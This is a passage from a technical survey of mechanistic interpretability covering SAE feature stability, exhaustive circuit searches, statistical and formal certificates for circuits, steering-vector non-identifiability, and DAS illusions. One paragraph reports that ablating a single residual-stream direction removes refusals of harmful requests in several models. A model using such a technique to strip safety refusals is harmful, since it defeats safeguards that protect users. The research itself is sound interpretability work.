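Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a pragmatically useful way of dividing up activation space, which doesn't require there to be one correct list of features. The stable latents are some evidence that such a list exists. They recur when SAEs are trained from different starting weights, and they account for most of what helps GPT-2 predict text. They also almost disappear when the language model's weights are random, so something in the trained model must make SAEs more likely to learn them.

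Even perfect agreement between seeds wouldn't show that an SAE has found the model's own units, because the features could still depend on the size of the dictionary. Every seed might produce separate features for "blue" and "square" in a small dictionary, but a single "blue square" feature in a large one. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

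A useful description is enough for some purposes. A latent that reliably activates on legal citations can be used to detect them, whether or not the model treats them as a unit. It is much harder to show that a model lacks a feature. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could use a full list of features to verify that a model will never lie. A dictionary without a latent for lying can't establish this, because another seed or a larger dictionary might produce one.

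## Exhaustive searches for circuits and algorithms

When two sparse autoencoders give different results, the cause may be that each reconstructs the activations only approximately. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. They then know all the weights and activations, so any remaining ambiguity is in the explanation itself.

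In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained tiny MLPs to compute Boolean functions and listed every logic-gate explanation that passed the field's usual tests.

### Two strategies and their tests

Many researchers first find a circuit and then work out what it computes. Méloux and colleagues call this strategy "where-then-what". They accept a circuit if it reproduces the network's output on every input with the rest of the network turned off. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron in the circuit, and they accept it if each neuron's activation always agrees with its gate's output.

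The opposite strategy, "what-then-where", starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for the neurons that hold the result of each intermediate step. It tests them with interchange interventions, which must give the output the algorithm predicts for every pair of inputs.

We can try both on XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network with two hidden neurons can compute it as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

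| x | y | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons are necessary, so there is only one circuit, but it has eight interpretations. The first neuron computes "x and not y", and the second computes "y and not x". The output could be the OR of the two neurons or their XOR, because these gates differ only when both neurons are on, which never happens. We can also read an activation of 0 as "true" and 1 as "false" for either neuron or both, as long as we change the gates to match. There are therefore four ways to label the neurons, each with two possible output gates.

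An interchange intervention can tell the two output gates apart. If we run the network on (0, 1) but replace the first neuron's value with its value from (1, 0), both neurons are on and the output is 2. Any output above 0.5 counts as 1, so this result fits OR but not XOR.

### Thousands of explanations for XOR

In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues examined, 85 circuits reproduced the output perfectly. Each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, giving about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two proposed algorithms and looking for minimal mappings to the network, which use no more neurons than necessary. They found that 159 mappings passed every interchange intervention.

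The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Between the smallest and largest networks, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. The number fell when one network had to learn several functions at once. Méloux and colleagues also searched part of a network that classifies handwritten digits, and found 3,209 circuits that passed.

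### Which explanations conflict

Two explanations of a network can differ without contradicting each other. In the example, swapping "true" and "false" for a neuron changes the list of gates but not the computation it describes. Two circuits may also differ only because one contains a few harmless extra neurons. Both circuits are sufficient, and the larger one is misleading only if someone claims that all its parts are necessary.

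OR and XOR differ only in a state that no input produces. The choice between them matters for predicting the effect of an intervention, and an intervention can settle it.

The harder cases are those in which two algorithms with different intermediate steps both pass the interchange test in different neurons. Both may be correct, because a network can compute its answer in two ways and combine the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier studies in which networks ran several algorithms for one task side by side. The explanations then conflict only if each is presented as complete. A blog post on the XOR example, *paper spotlight is interpreting neural networks mathematically well defined* (2025), similarly treats the explanations as different abstractions of one computation. There is a separate dispute about whether an explanation should be unique at all.

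The total of 45,500 isn't broken down by these kinds of difference. To sort the explanations, we need a criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that they are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this criterion, swapping the labels "true" and "false" gives an equivalent interpretation, but replacing an OR output gate with XOR does not, because some networks would output 0 when both neurons are on.

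Sun and Toneva also estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without stating what it is. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the interpretation. They then check whether a network's hidden vectors resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if the vectors always do and 1 if they do half the time, as expected if the networks were interchangeable.

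The score was tested on six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

However, the method needs a circuit before it can make variants. If several circuits pass the usual tests, they differ in which components the researcher can safely alter, so the score may depend on which circuit the researcher picks.

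### Whether tiny networks exaggerate the problem

XOR needs only two hidden neurons, so a larger network has many to spare, and many subsets of its neurons can compute the function. A language model has to fit a huge number of tasks into its weights, which might leave less room for alternatives. The number of explanations drops when a network learns several functions, which supports this objection.

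But larger networks had more explanations when the task stayed the same. A language model is also enormous compared with any single narrow task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. So we can't infer from the objection what to expect in language models.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect alternatives there too. It proves that a model can have several circuits for one task that barely overlap but all closely reproduce its behaviour. The argument relies on the number of possible subsets of components. Suppose 30 components each change a logit by at most 1. They have more than a billion subsets, but their total effects all lie within a range of 30, so some subsets must have almost identical total effects. If the logit for the model's answer is well above the others, small differences between circuits don't change the prediction.

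The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not that each is a good explanation. Two subsets whose effects happen to add up to the same total on the tested prompts could add up to different totals on new prompts or under intervention.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested the question on pretrained language models from three families. It checked every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would normally report as responsible for an answer. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. So the problem also occurs outside toy networks, but the toy results may exaggerate it for high-confidence answers. The search covered only subsets of a chosen group, so there may be more alternatives elsewhere in the model.

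Setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing their activations with values from other inputs. A claim that certain neurons form the circuit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the other neurons were disabled.

Standard circuit discovery methods for language models would miss any alternatives. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that these methods take a dataset for a task and return one circuit. They don't check whether the model processes all the examples in the same way, and they can't return a second circuit if it doesn't.

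### Circuits in networks with equal accuracy

An exhaustive search can also compare networks that perform equally well. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of 1s seen so far was odd or even. All 30 reached perfect accuracy.

He and colleagues searched for each network's circuit by using interchange interventions to find hidden units that carry the running answer. Halfway through a sequence, they replaced some units' activations with those produced by a different first half, then checked whether the final output fitted the new first half. Six units have only 64 subsets, so they could calculate each subset's success rate exactly.

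The paper defines the size of a circuit as the smallest number of units that succeed more than 90% of the time. The circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen, and four units in one. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't determine how many units carry the answer.

They repeated the experiment on attention heads in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. Each prompt mentions two people, such as Mary and John, then names one of them again and stops where a name should follow, as in "John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the name that appears only once. Each prompt is paired with another that repeats the other name, which changes the correct answer. They copied the outputs of some heads at the last token from one prompt to the other and checked whether the model then preferred the answer to the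 prompt the outputs came from. They tested all 16,384 subsets of each model's 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. To check for smaller circuits they might have missed, they also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of heads.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three heads | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% | Layers of the smallest set for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
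| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 7, 8, 8 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8, 9 |

All six models answered at least 98.9% of the prompts correctly. GPT-2 small needed three heads to reach the 90% threshold, and the others needed two. This difference may not come from the seed alone, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately and the other five scale their attention scores differently.

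In all five models, the smallest set has one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10, counting from 0. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, but the layers have a fixed order, so a claim about layers could carry over to a new seed even though a claim about head 8.4 would not.

The sizes also depend on the threshold. If we required 91% instead of 90%, GPT-2 small would need four heads, and seeds 49 and 343 would need three. He and colleagues followed the model with seed 21 through the second half of its training, when its accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. Its best pair fell from 95.8% to 93.7% and later rose to 96.3%, so the number of heads needed for 95% went from two to three and back to two. Counting heads makes this change of a few percentage points look larger than it was.

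In each of these models, only one set of the smallest size passed the 90% threshold. In each of the five seed models, it was one of all 10,296 pairs of heads, and in GPT-2 small it was one of the sets of three drawn from the 14 heads. Unlike the XOR search, then, searching only whole heads at one position and requiring the smallest set gave a unique answer. But many larger sets also passed, and a search over neurons might have given several answers.

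### When evidence can settle a claim

Claims about a large model's circuits rest on samples of prompts. He and colleagues ask how many trials it takes to establish such a claim. They call a testing rule a certificate if it confirms a false claim with probability at most α, regardless of the network's internals and when the researcher stops testing.

The answer depends on the networks for which the claim is false. For each of them, we can calculate how different the results of a trial would be from those of the real network, measured by KL divergence. Let D be this difference for the network that is hardest to tell apart from the real one, when the researcher divides the trials between experiments in the best way. If D is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. If D is positive, a certificate that is sure to confirm the claim eventually needs at least

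log(1/α) / D

trials on average. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, this is about 300.

In the earlier two-neuron network, if we can see only outputs, D is zero for any claim about the size of the first neuron's activation, because a rescaled network gives the same outputs. He and colleagues give a similar example with two small noisy systems. One has four units that feed back into one another, and in the other each unit passes a signal to the next. The output's response to the input after two steps is the same in both systems, so no number of tests of that response can show whether there is feedback. If a researcher also records one internal unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1.

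Recordings can also leave internal quantities undetermined. In another example, two units are hidden, and a researcher who records the other units can learn only the product of the hidden units' reliabilities, however long the recording. By setting one of the hidden units directly, the researcher can distinguish systems that looked identical in the recordings.

To test a claim about a circuit, each trial swaps a set of heads on a new pair of prompts and either succeeds or fails. Suppose the claim is that a set succeeds more than 90% of the time. The nearest network for which this is false succeeds exactly 90% of the time. For the best pair in seed 81, which succeeds 97.5% of the time, D is about 0.043 and the minimum is about 70 trials. For the best three heads in GPT-2 small, which succeed 90.5% of the time, D is about 0.00014 and the minimum is about 21,000. The certificates that He and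 colleagues ran took more trials, with medians of 391 and 93,916, partly because they also had to find the right set among many candidates. Near the threshold, halving the distance to it roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

Researchers often skip this step. They test many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and report the best score, which is usually too high because it is the highest of many noisy scores. When the best candidate's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, a candidate still appeared to reach it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

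### Auditing language models

He and colleagues next audited seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks, such as recalling a country's capital. For each model and task, they used a search to propose small sets of heads. Before the final tests, they registered claims of the form "at most k heads are enough", along with how many trials each should take.

They registered 224 claims and dropped one because testing it would have taken too much computation. They certified 220 of the other 223, using between 32 and 45,329 trials each. The number of trials fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. All three failures were for the smallest model at a threshold of 98%. The sets that were tested the most had success rates between 98.04% and 98.10%, so the claims were probably true but too close to the threshold to certify.

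Showing that no smaller set is enough takes many more trials. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, certifying that at most three heads carry the capital took one good set and 100 trials. Ruling out all 336 single heads took 800 trials, and ruling out all 56,280 pairs took 114,148, so the model needs exactly three heads. Qwen2.5-3B also needs three, but Qwen2.5-1.5B needs only two, although all three models recall capitals almost perfectly.

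A certificate that three heads are enough doesn't show that they are the only three that work. Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 6.3 million possible sets of three heads, and each claim listed at most six candidates, so any number of the others might pass too.

The certificate also doesn't identify the algorithm. The swaps happen only at the last token, so earlier layers and positions may have done most of the computation needed to find the answer before these heads pass it on. Two models could both need three heads but use them differently. The prompts also came from templates, so the guarantee doesn't extend to questions worded differently.

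Each certificate allows a 5% chance of confirming a false claim, so if all 223 claims had been false, we would expect up to about 11 false certificates. He and colleagues therefore retested every certified set on new prompts. All 220 again exceeded their thresholds, and for 215 the margin was too large to plausibly be due to chance.

They applied the same method to refusals of harmful requests. In the five models that refused most such requests, removing a single direction from the residual stream cut the refusal rate from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. They needed at most 200 trials per model to certify that some direction prevents refusal more than 90% of the time. This shows that one direction is enough to disable refusal, but other directions might do so too. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so the result doesn't show that the models gave useful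 answers.

### Guarantees that a circuit is faithful and minimal

A circuit that matches a network on a sample of inputs may fail on slightly different inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use software that can prove statements about a neural network for a continuous range of inputs. They give the network and the circuit the same input, and the software checks that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount for any input in the range. They can also let the activations outside the circuit vary over a range, instead of fixing them at zero or at their average.

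The table compares two versions of a search that removes components from a circuit one at a time, as long as the circuit still passes a check. One version checks the circuit on samples, and the other requires a proof. For each version, the table shows how many of the resulting circuits stayed faithful throughout the neighbourhood of the test images.

| Image task | Circuits from samples that stayed faithful | Circuits from proofs that stayed faithful | Average components (samples, proofs) | Average time in seconds (samples, proofs) |
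|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.3, 612 |
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.2, 2,971 |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.1, 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01, 180 |

The method guarantees the 100% figure, so the more informative result is that the circuits needed only slightly more components. The proofs took minutes or nearly an hour even for small image networks, and current software can't handle large language models.

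Requiring a circuit to be faithful, or even minimal, still leaves more than one candidate. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines six components by XOR. The first equals the input x₂, the second and third both equal x₁, the fourth and fifth both equal x₁ XOR x₂, and the sixth is always 0. The equal pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

Of the 64 subsets of components, 16 give the correct output on every input. If we accept only those from which we can't remove anything without causing an error, five remain: the first component alone, and four pairs that each combine x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂. The smallest is the first component. This circuit reproduces the output but may not describe everything the network does, because flipping any of the other five components would also flip the network's output.

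A search that removes one component at a time can also stop too early. The first three components form a correct circuit, and removing any one of them causes an error, so the search stops there, even though removing the second and third together causes no error. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also give conditions on the ranges of inputs and activations under which this holds.

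To find the smallest circuit in such cases, they look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest collection that includes a component from each blocking set found so far is therefore no larger than any faithful circuit. If that collection is itself faithful, no smaller faithful circuit exists, though another of the same size might.

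### Guarantees that a circuit is stable

The circuit a method finds can also change when researchers use different examples of the same behaviour. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, cite earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts substantially changed the circuit that a standard method found. They make any such method more stable by running it on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeping only the components it includes in nearly all the runs.

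This gives a guarantee in terms of edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If each run drops an example with probability p and a component must appear in more than a share τ of runs, its place in the circuit is safe from up to

log(1.5 − τ) / log p

edits, rounded down. The confidence is 99.9%. In most of the image experiments, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. With larger datasets, they could drop more examples in each run and guarantee stability for up to 59 edits.

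In GPT-2 small, the stable circuit for choosing the right name used 12.9% of the connections between components, while the circuit found by the ordinary method used 30%. Both circuits answered every test prompt correctly, so much of the ordinary circuit was unnecessary for these prompts. Its extra connections may have depended on which examples the researchers chose.

The image results are harder to interpret. Anani and colleagues found a circuit for each of 100 classes, such as crocodiles, and measured how often it recognised images of that class. On ordinary photographs, the stable circuits averaged 95%, the ordinary circuits 83% and the full network 78%. On a set of difficult photographs, the stable circuits averaged 94% and the full network 7%. A circuit that answers correctly where the network fails isn't reproducing the network's behaviour. They also tested each circuit only on images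 of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles.

Stability also applies to only one discovery method at a time. Another method could return a different circuit that is just as stable. Similarly, sparse autoencoders of different sizes can return different features. In the XOR network, a search that always picked the same one of the 85 circuits would be perfectly stable, but the other 84 would fit the network equally well.

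## Interventions on learned directions and mappings

A circuit search chooses among a finite number of heads or neurons. Researchers also intervene on directions in activation space, of which there are infinitely many, and they often find a direction by training it to have the effect they expect. When such an intervention works, the effect may come from something the network normally does or from something that training the direction added.

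### Steering vectors with the same effect

To make a steering vector that shifts a model towards formal language, a researcher can run the model on pairs of formal and informal prompts and take the average difference between their activations at some layer. The researcher then adds the steering vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activation vector h for a new prompt, so the later layers receive h + αv.

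Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can't single out one such vector. Let J be the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each logit changes with each entry of h. For small α,

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + α·J·v.

If J·u = 0 for some vector u, then J·(v + u) = J·v, so v + u has the same first-order effect as v. All such vectors u form the null space of J. If the null space contains a nonzero vector, then infinitely many steering vectors have the same first-order effect as v on that prompt.

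The algebra is correct, but J depends on the prompt. Suppose h has two entries and the output is ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂). At h = (1, −1), only the first entry affects the output, so the steering vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) both raise it from 1 to 2. At h = (−1, 1), only the second entry affects the output, and the same vectors give 1 and 1.5. The null spaces at the two prompts have no direction in common. The argument also fails for larger steps. At the first prompt, the steering vector (1, 1.5) gives 2.5 instead of 2, because it makes the second entry positive.

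The residual stream just before the logits has the same problem in a model with RMSNorm, where lengthening h doesn't change the logits. If the unembedding matrix has full rank, the direction of h is the only direction in the null space. This direction differs from prompt to prompt, but the proof uses a single null space for all prompts.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of this null space from how much activations vary, not from J. Across 200 prompts, the activations of Llama-3.1-8B varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But with one vector per prompt, 200 prompts can show variation in at most 199 directions. And pushing activations along a direction in which they never vary may still affect the output strongly. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions without appreciable variation match the null space of J.

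### The steering experiments

They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits, including formality and sentiment, and used classifiers to score the generated texts. On 100 prompts, they compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it. They measured the effect of the added vector with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

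The random vectors had length 1, but v was a difference of activations that had not been rescaled. If v had length 10, for example, adding a random vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees. Chance alone would make two sets of 100 independent texts with the same true average differ by about 0.11 on average. The result suggests that the random vectors did almost nothing, which we would expect of very small vectors whether or not they lay in a null space.

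Another of their experiments measured how far random vectors of the same length as v moved the logits. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits 85–105% as far as steering with v did, and in Llama 54–84% as far. To first order, a vector in the null space wouldn't have moved them at all.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits even further than adding a perpendicular vector did. But the replacement also removes v, which makes the change about √2 times as long. If every direction mattered equally, adding a perpendicular vector would move the logits about 0.71 (1/√2) times as far as the replacement. In Qwen, the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73.

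They also extracted a second vector for each trait, the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, this vector had a cosine similarity of −0.54 with v, but the scores for the two vectors differed by a d of only 0.19. Two such vectors can have the same effect, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed them much.

The method they used to find the second vector supports this explanation. It determines a direction only up to its sign, so it could equally have returned the opposite vector, which has the opposite first-order effect. If steering had moved the scores far and nothing had corrected the signs, we would expect strong disagreement in about half of the ten combinations of trait and model, but the largest d was 0.25. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that steering reliably shifted behaviour, though their tables of trait scores compare steered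 texts only with one another.

When they varied the type of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to more variable scores for these traits. But d divides by the standard deviation, so more variable scores would lower d for the same difference.

A weaker form of their conclusion still holds despite these problems. The average trait score over a set of prompts is a single number, so to first order it depends on the steering vector only through one dot product. This leaves 4,095 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions free. So even if adding v raises a formality score, that doesn't show that v is the model's own direction for formality. More detailed measurements would narrow the choice, since another vector might raise formality equally but also change the text's topic. Recorded activations determine the average difference between activations on formal and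 informal prompts exactly, but not which part of that difference changes the model's behaviour.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Researchers can also apply an interchange intervention to a single direction. To patch along a direction d of length 1, we take the activation vector h and give it the component along d that it has on another input, where the vector is h′:

h + (d·h′ − d·h)·d.

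Patching along d leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns d by gradient descent, training it so that the patch changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed for a misleading reason. Its example is a linear network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit holds x but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries x to the output.

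Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in values from a run on 5.

| What we patch | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| all three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching either of the first two units separately has no effect, but patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines them, works as well as patching the third unit. The first unit differs by 4 between the two inputs. The patch adds half of this difference to the dormant unit, and the output doubles the added amount.

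It is less clear that this direction is the wrong one. The network is linear, so we can rotate its hidden layer without changing its function. With (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3 as the new axes, the first unit is the supposedly misleading direction, and it is the only one that carries x to the output. The second holds x but has no effect, and the third is dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their toy network are artificial for this reason. But they argue that a similar change of coordinates in a real model would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

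They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the name that appears only once. Earlier work had traced a signal about the position of the repeated name from heads in layers 7 and 8 to heads in later layers, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. But DAS found a direction in the activation space of this MLP's 3,072 neurons along which patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, where 100% would leave the two names tied on average. This patch changed the prediction in only 4.2% of cases. Patching the whole MLP layer instead strengthened the preference for the correct name by 8%.

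Many directions in an MLP layer's hidden activations have no effect on the layer's output. This layer's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden dimensions to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. That null space is exact and is the same for every prompt, unlike the null space of a Jacobian.

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components. They think this may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers where other tests don't locate it. Patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights, and such an edit can activate a dormant pathway even if the layer never stored the fact.

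In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The rotated toy network gives some support to their objection to the definition, because the same direction looks illusory in one set of coordinates and natural in another.

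The disagreement also depends on what a patch is meant to show. A successful patch shows that the network can respond to a direction in the expected way. To show that the network uses the direction on ordinary inputs, we also need evidence that the effect occurs without the patch.

### Comparing a direction with the whole state

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of intervening on a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation vector at the same place. Patching the whole vector involves no training, so its effect comes from the network.

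Let Δ be the difference between the two inputs' activation vectors and w the gradient of the output. To first order, patching the whole vector changes the output by w·Δ, and patching along a unit vector d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). The effects of patching along each direction in a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

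In the three-unit network, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1), so patching the whole vector raises the output by 4. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w raises it by about 8.3, to 9.3, although the network outputs only 5 on the other input. Patching along all the perpendicular directions together lowers it by 4.3. A training objective that always rewards a larger effect selects the halfway direction. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding greater confidence in the expected answer.

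If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the halfway direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole vector. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the logits. At that angle, the ratio would be about 3.3.

They trained DAS directions in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, at a point where patching the whole vector has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-vector patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, with a median of 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-vector effect, depending on the model. When they repeated the training from the same starting directions with a loss that targeted the whole-vector effect, the results were a median of 3.0% away from it. Most of the excess therefore came from the objective rather than the network.

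Patching along the DAS direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places inside six smaller models. A direction that wasn't trained can also have a larger effect than the whole vector. On most tasks, patching along the average difference between two classes of input gave 0.88 times the whole-vector effect, and the average gradient gave 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times.

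This matters for benchmarks that rank methods by the size of their effects. On CausalGym, one such benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole vector. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that DAS has found the variable more precisely.

The comparison casts doubt on the MLP direction in GPT-2, which had an effect of 46.7% against −8% for the whole layer. But it can't establish whether a direction is the right one. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual vector. Yet after several further tests, they consider this direction faithful to the model's computation. And in the three-unit network, the disputed direction has the same effect as the whole vector, so the comparison gives no reason to doubt it.

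The effect of a whole vector can also be near zero because the effects of its two parts cancel. Makelov and colleagues note that one can describe their MLP direction this way, but they find it implausible that so many layers would contain two working parts that cancel.

### Maps that align any algorithm

Steering and DAS both treat a variable as a direction or a flat subspace. An alignment map can be more general. It is an invertible function φ that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variables of a proposed algorithm. To intervene on a variable, we apply φ to the activations from two inputs, copy that variable's coordinates from one to the other, convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network on it. DAS restricts φ to rotations and reflections.

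The exhaustive search of tiny networks found many mappings even when each variable had to correspond to a group of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes the interchange test in every network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
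- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some activation vector makes the network give that answer without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to assign a neuron to each step of the algorithm in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

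The proof first constructs the map φ so that each coordinate encodes the whole input, which is possible because every input has its own activations. A single real number can hold this code because there are only countably many inputs. We can then compute any variable of the algorithm from any coordinate.

After a swap, different coordinates contain codes for different inputs. No ordinary run produces such a combination, so we can choose which activations φ⁻¹ returns for it, and we choose some that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. There are always unused activation vectors to choose from, because only countably many combinations can occur and uncountably many vectors lead to each output.

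In the earlier network that adds three numbers, one swap distinguished the x + y hypothesis, which predicts an output of 14, from the y + z hypothesis, which predicts 13. If any map is allowed, one map can return activations that lead to 14 and another can return activations that lead to 13, so both hypotheses pass for every pair of inputs. In each case, the map computes the sum, and the network only converts the activations into an answer.

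### Maps fitted to untrained models

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't show that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps made from invertible neural networks of various sizes. They measured interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

One task was to compare two pairs of vectors and report whether both pairs matched or both differed. In a small MLP trained on this task, rotations worked well in the early layers but much worse in the third. This suggested that the third layer no longer stored the two comparisons separately. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the conclusion depended on the kind of map. The most complex map reached over 80% even when the MLP had random weights.

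Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the task of choosing the right name. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size. The randomly initialised models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last assumption.

This is possible because interchange accuracy is measured only on runs with a swap. Without a swap, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the untrained model's output is as useless as before, but when there is a swap, the map can supply activations that happen to lead to the right name.

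However, the trained maps could not fit every proposed algorithm. In the task with pairs of vectors, one algorithm starts by copying the first vector. Accuracy for this algorithm stayed near 50% even with the nonlinear map, probably because the map was too small.

The complexity of the map also mattered less as the language model improved. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, but maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely.

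### Which maps to allow

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost every physical system implements almost every computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, respond by defining implementation relative to a class of permitted translations.

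They illustrate the difficulty with two circuits that each take four bits. The first circuit computes B₁, which is 1 if the first two bits are equal, and B₂, which is 1 if the last two are equal. It outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The second circuit also computes B₁, but computes the final answer D directly from the four bits and copies it to the output. Since B₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ equals D, an invertible translation turns the second circuit into the first.

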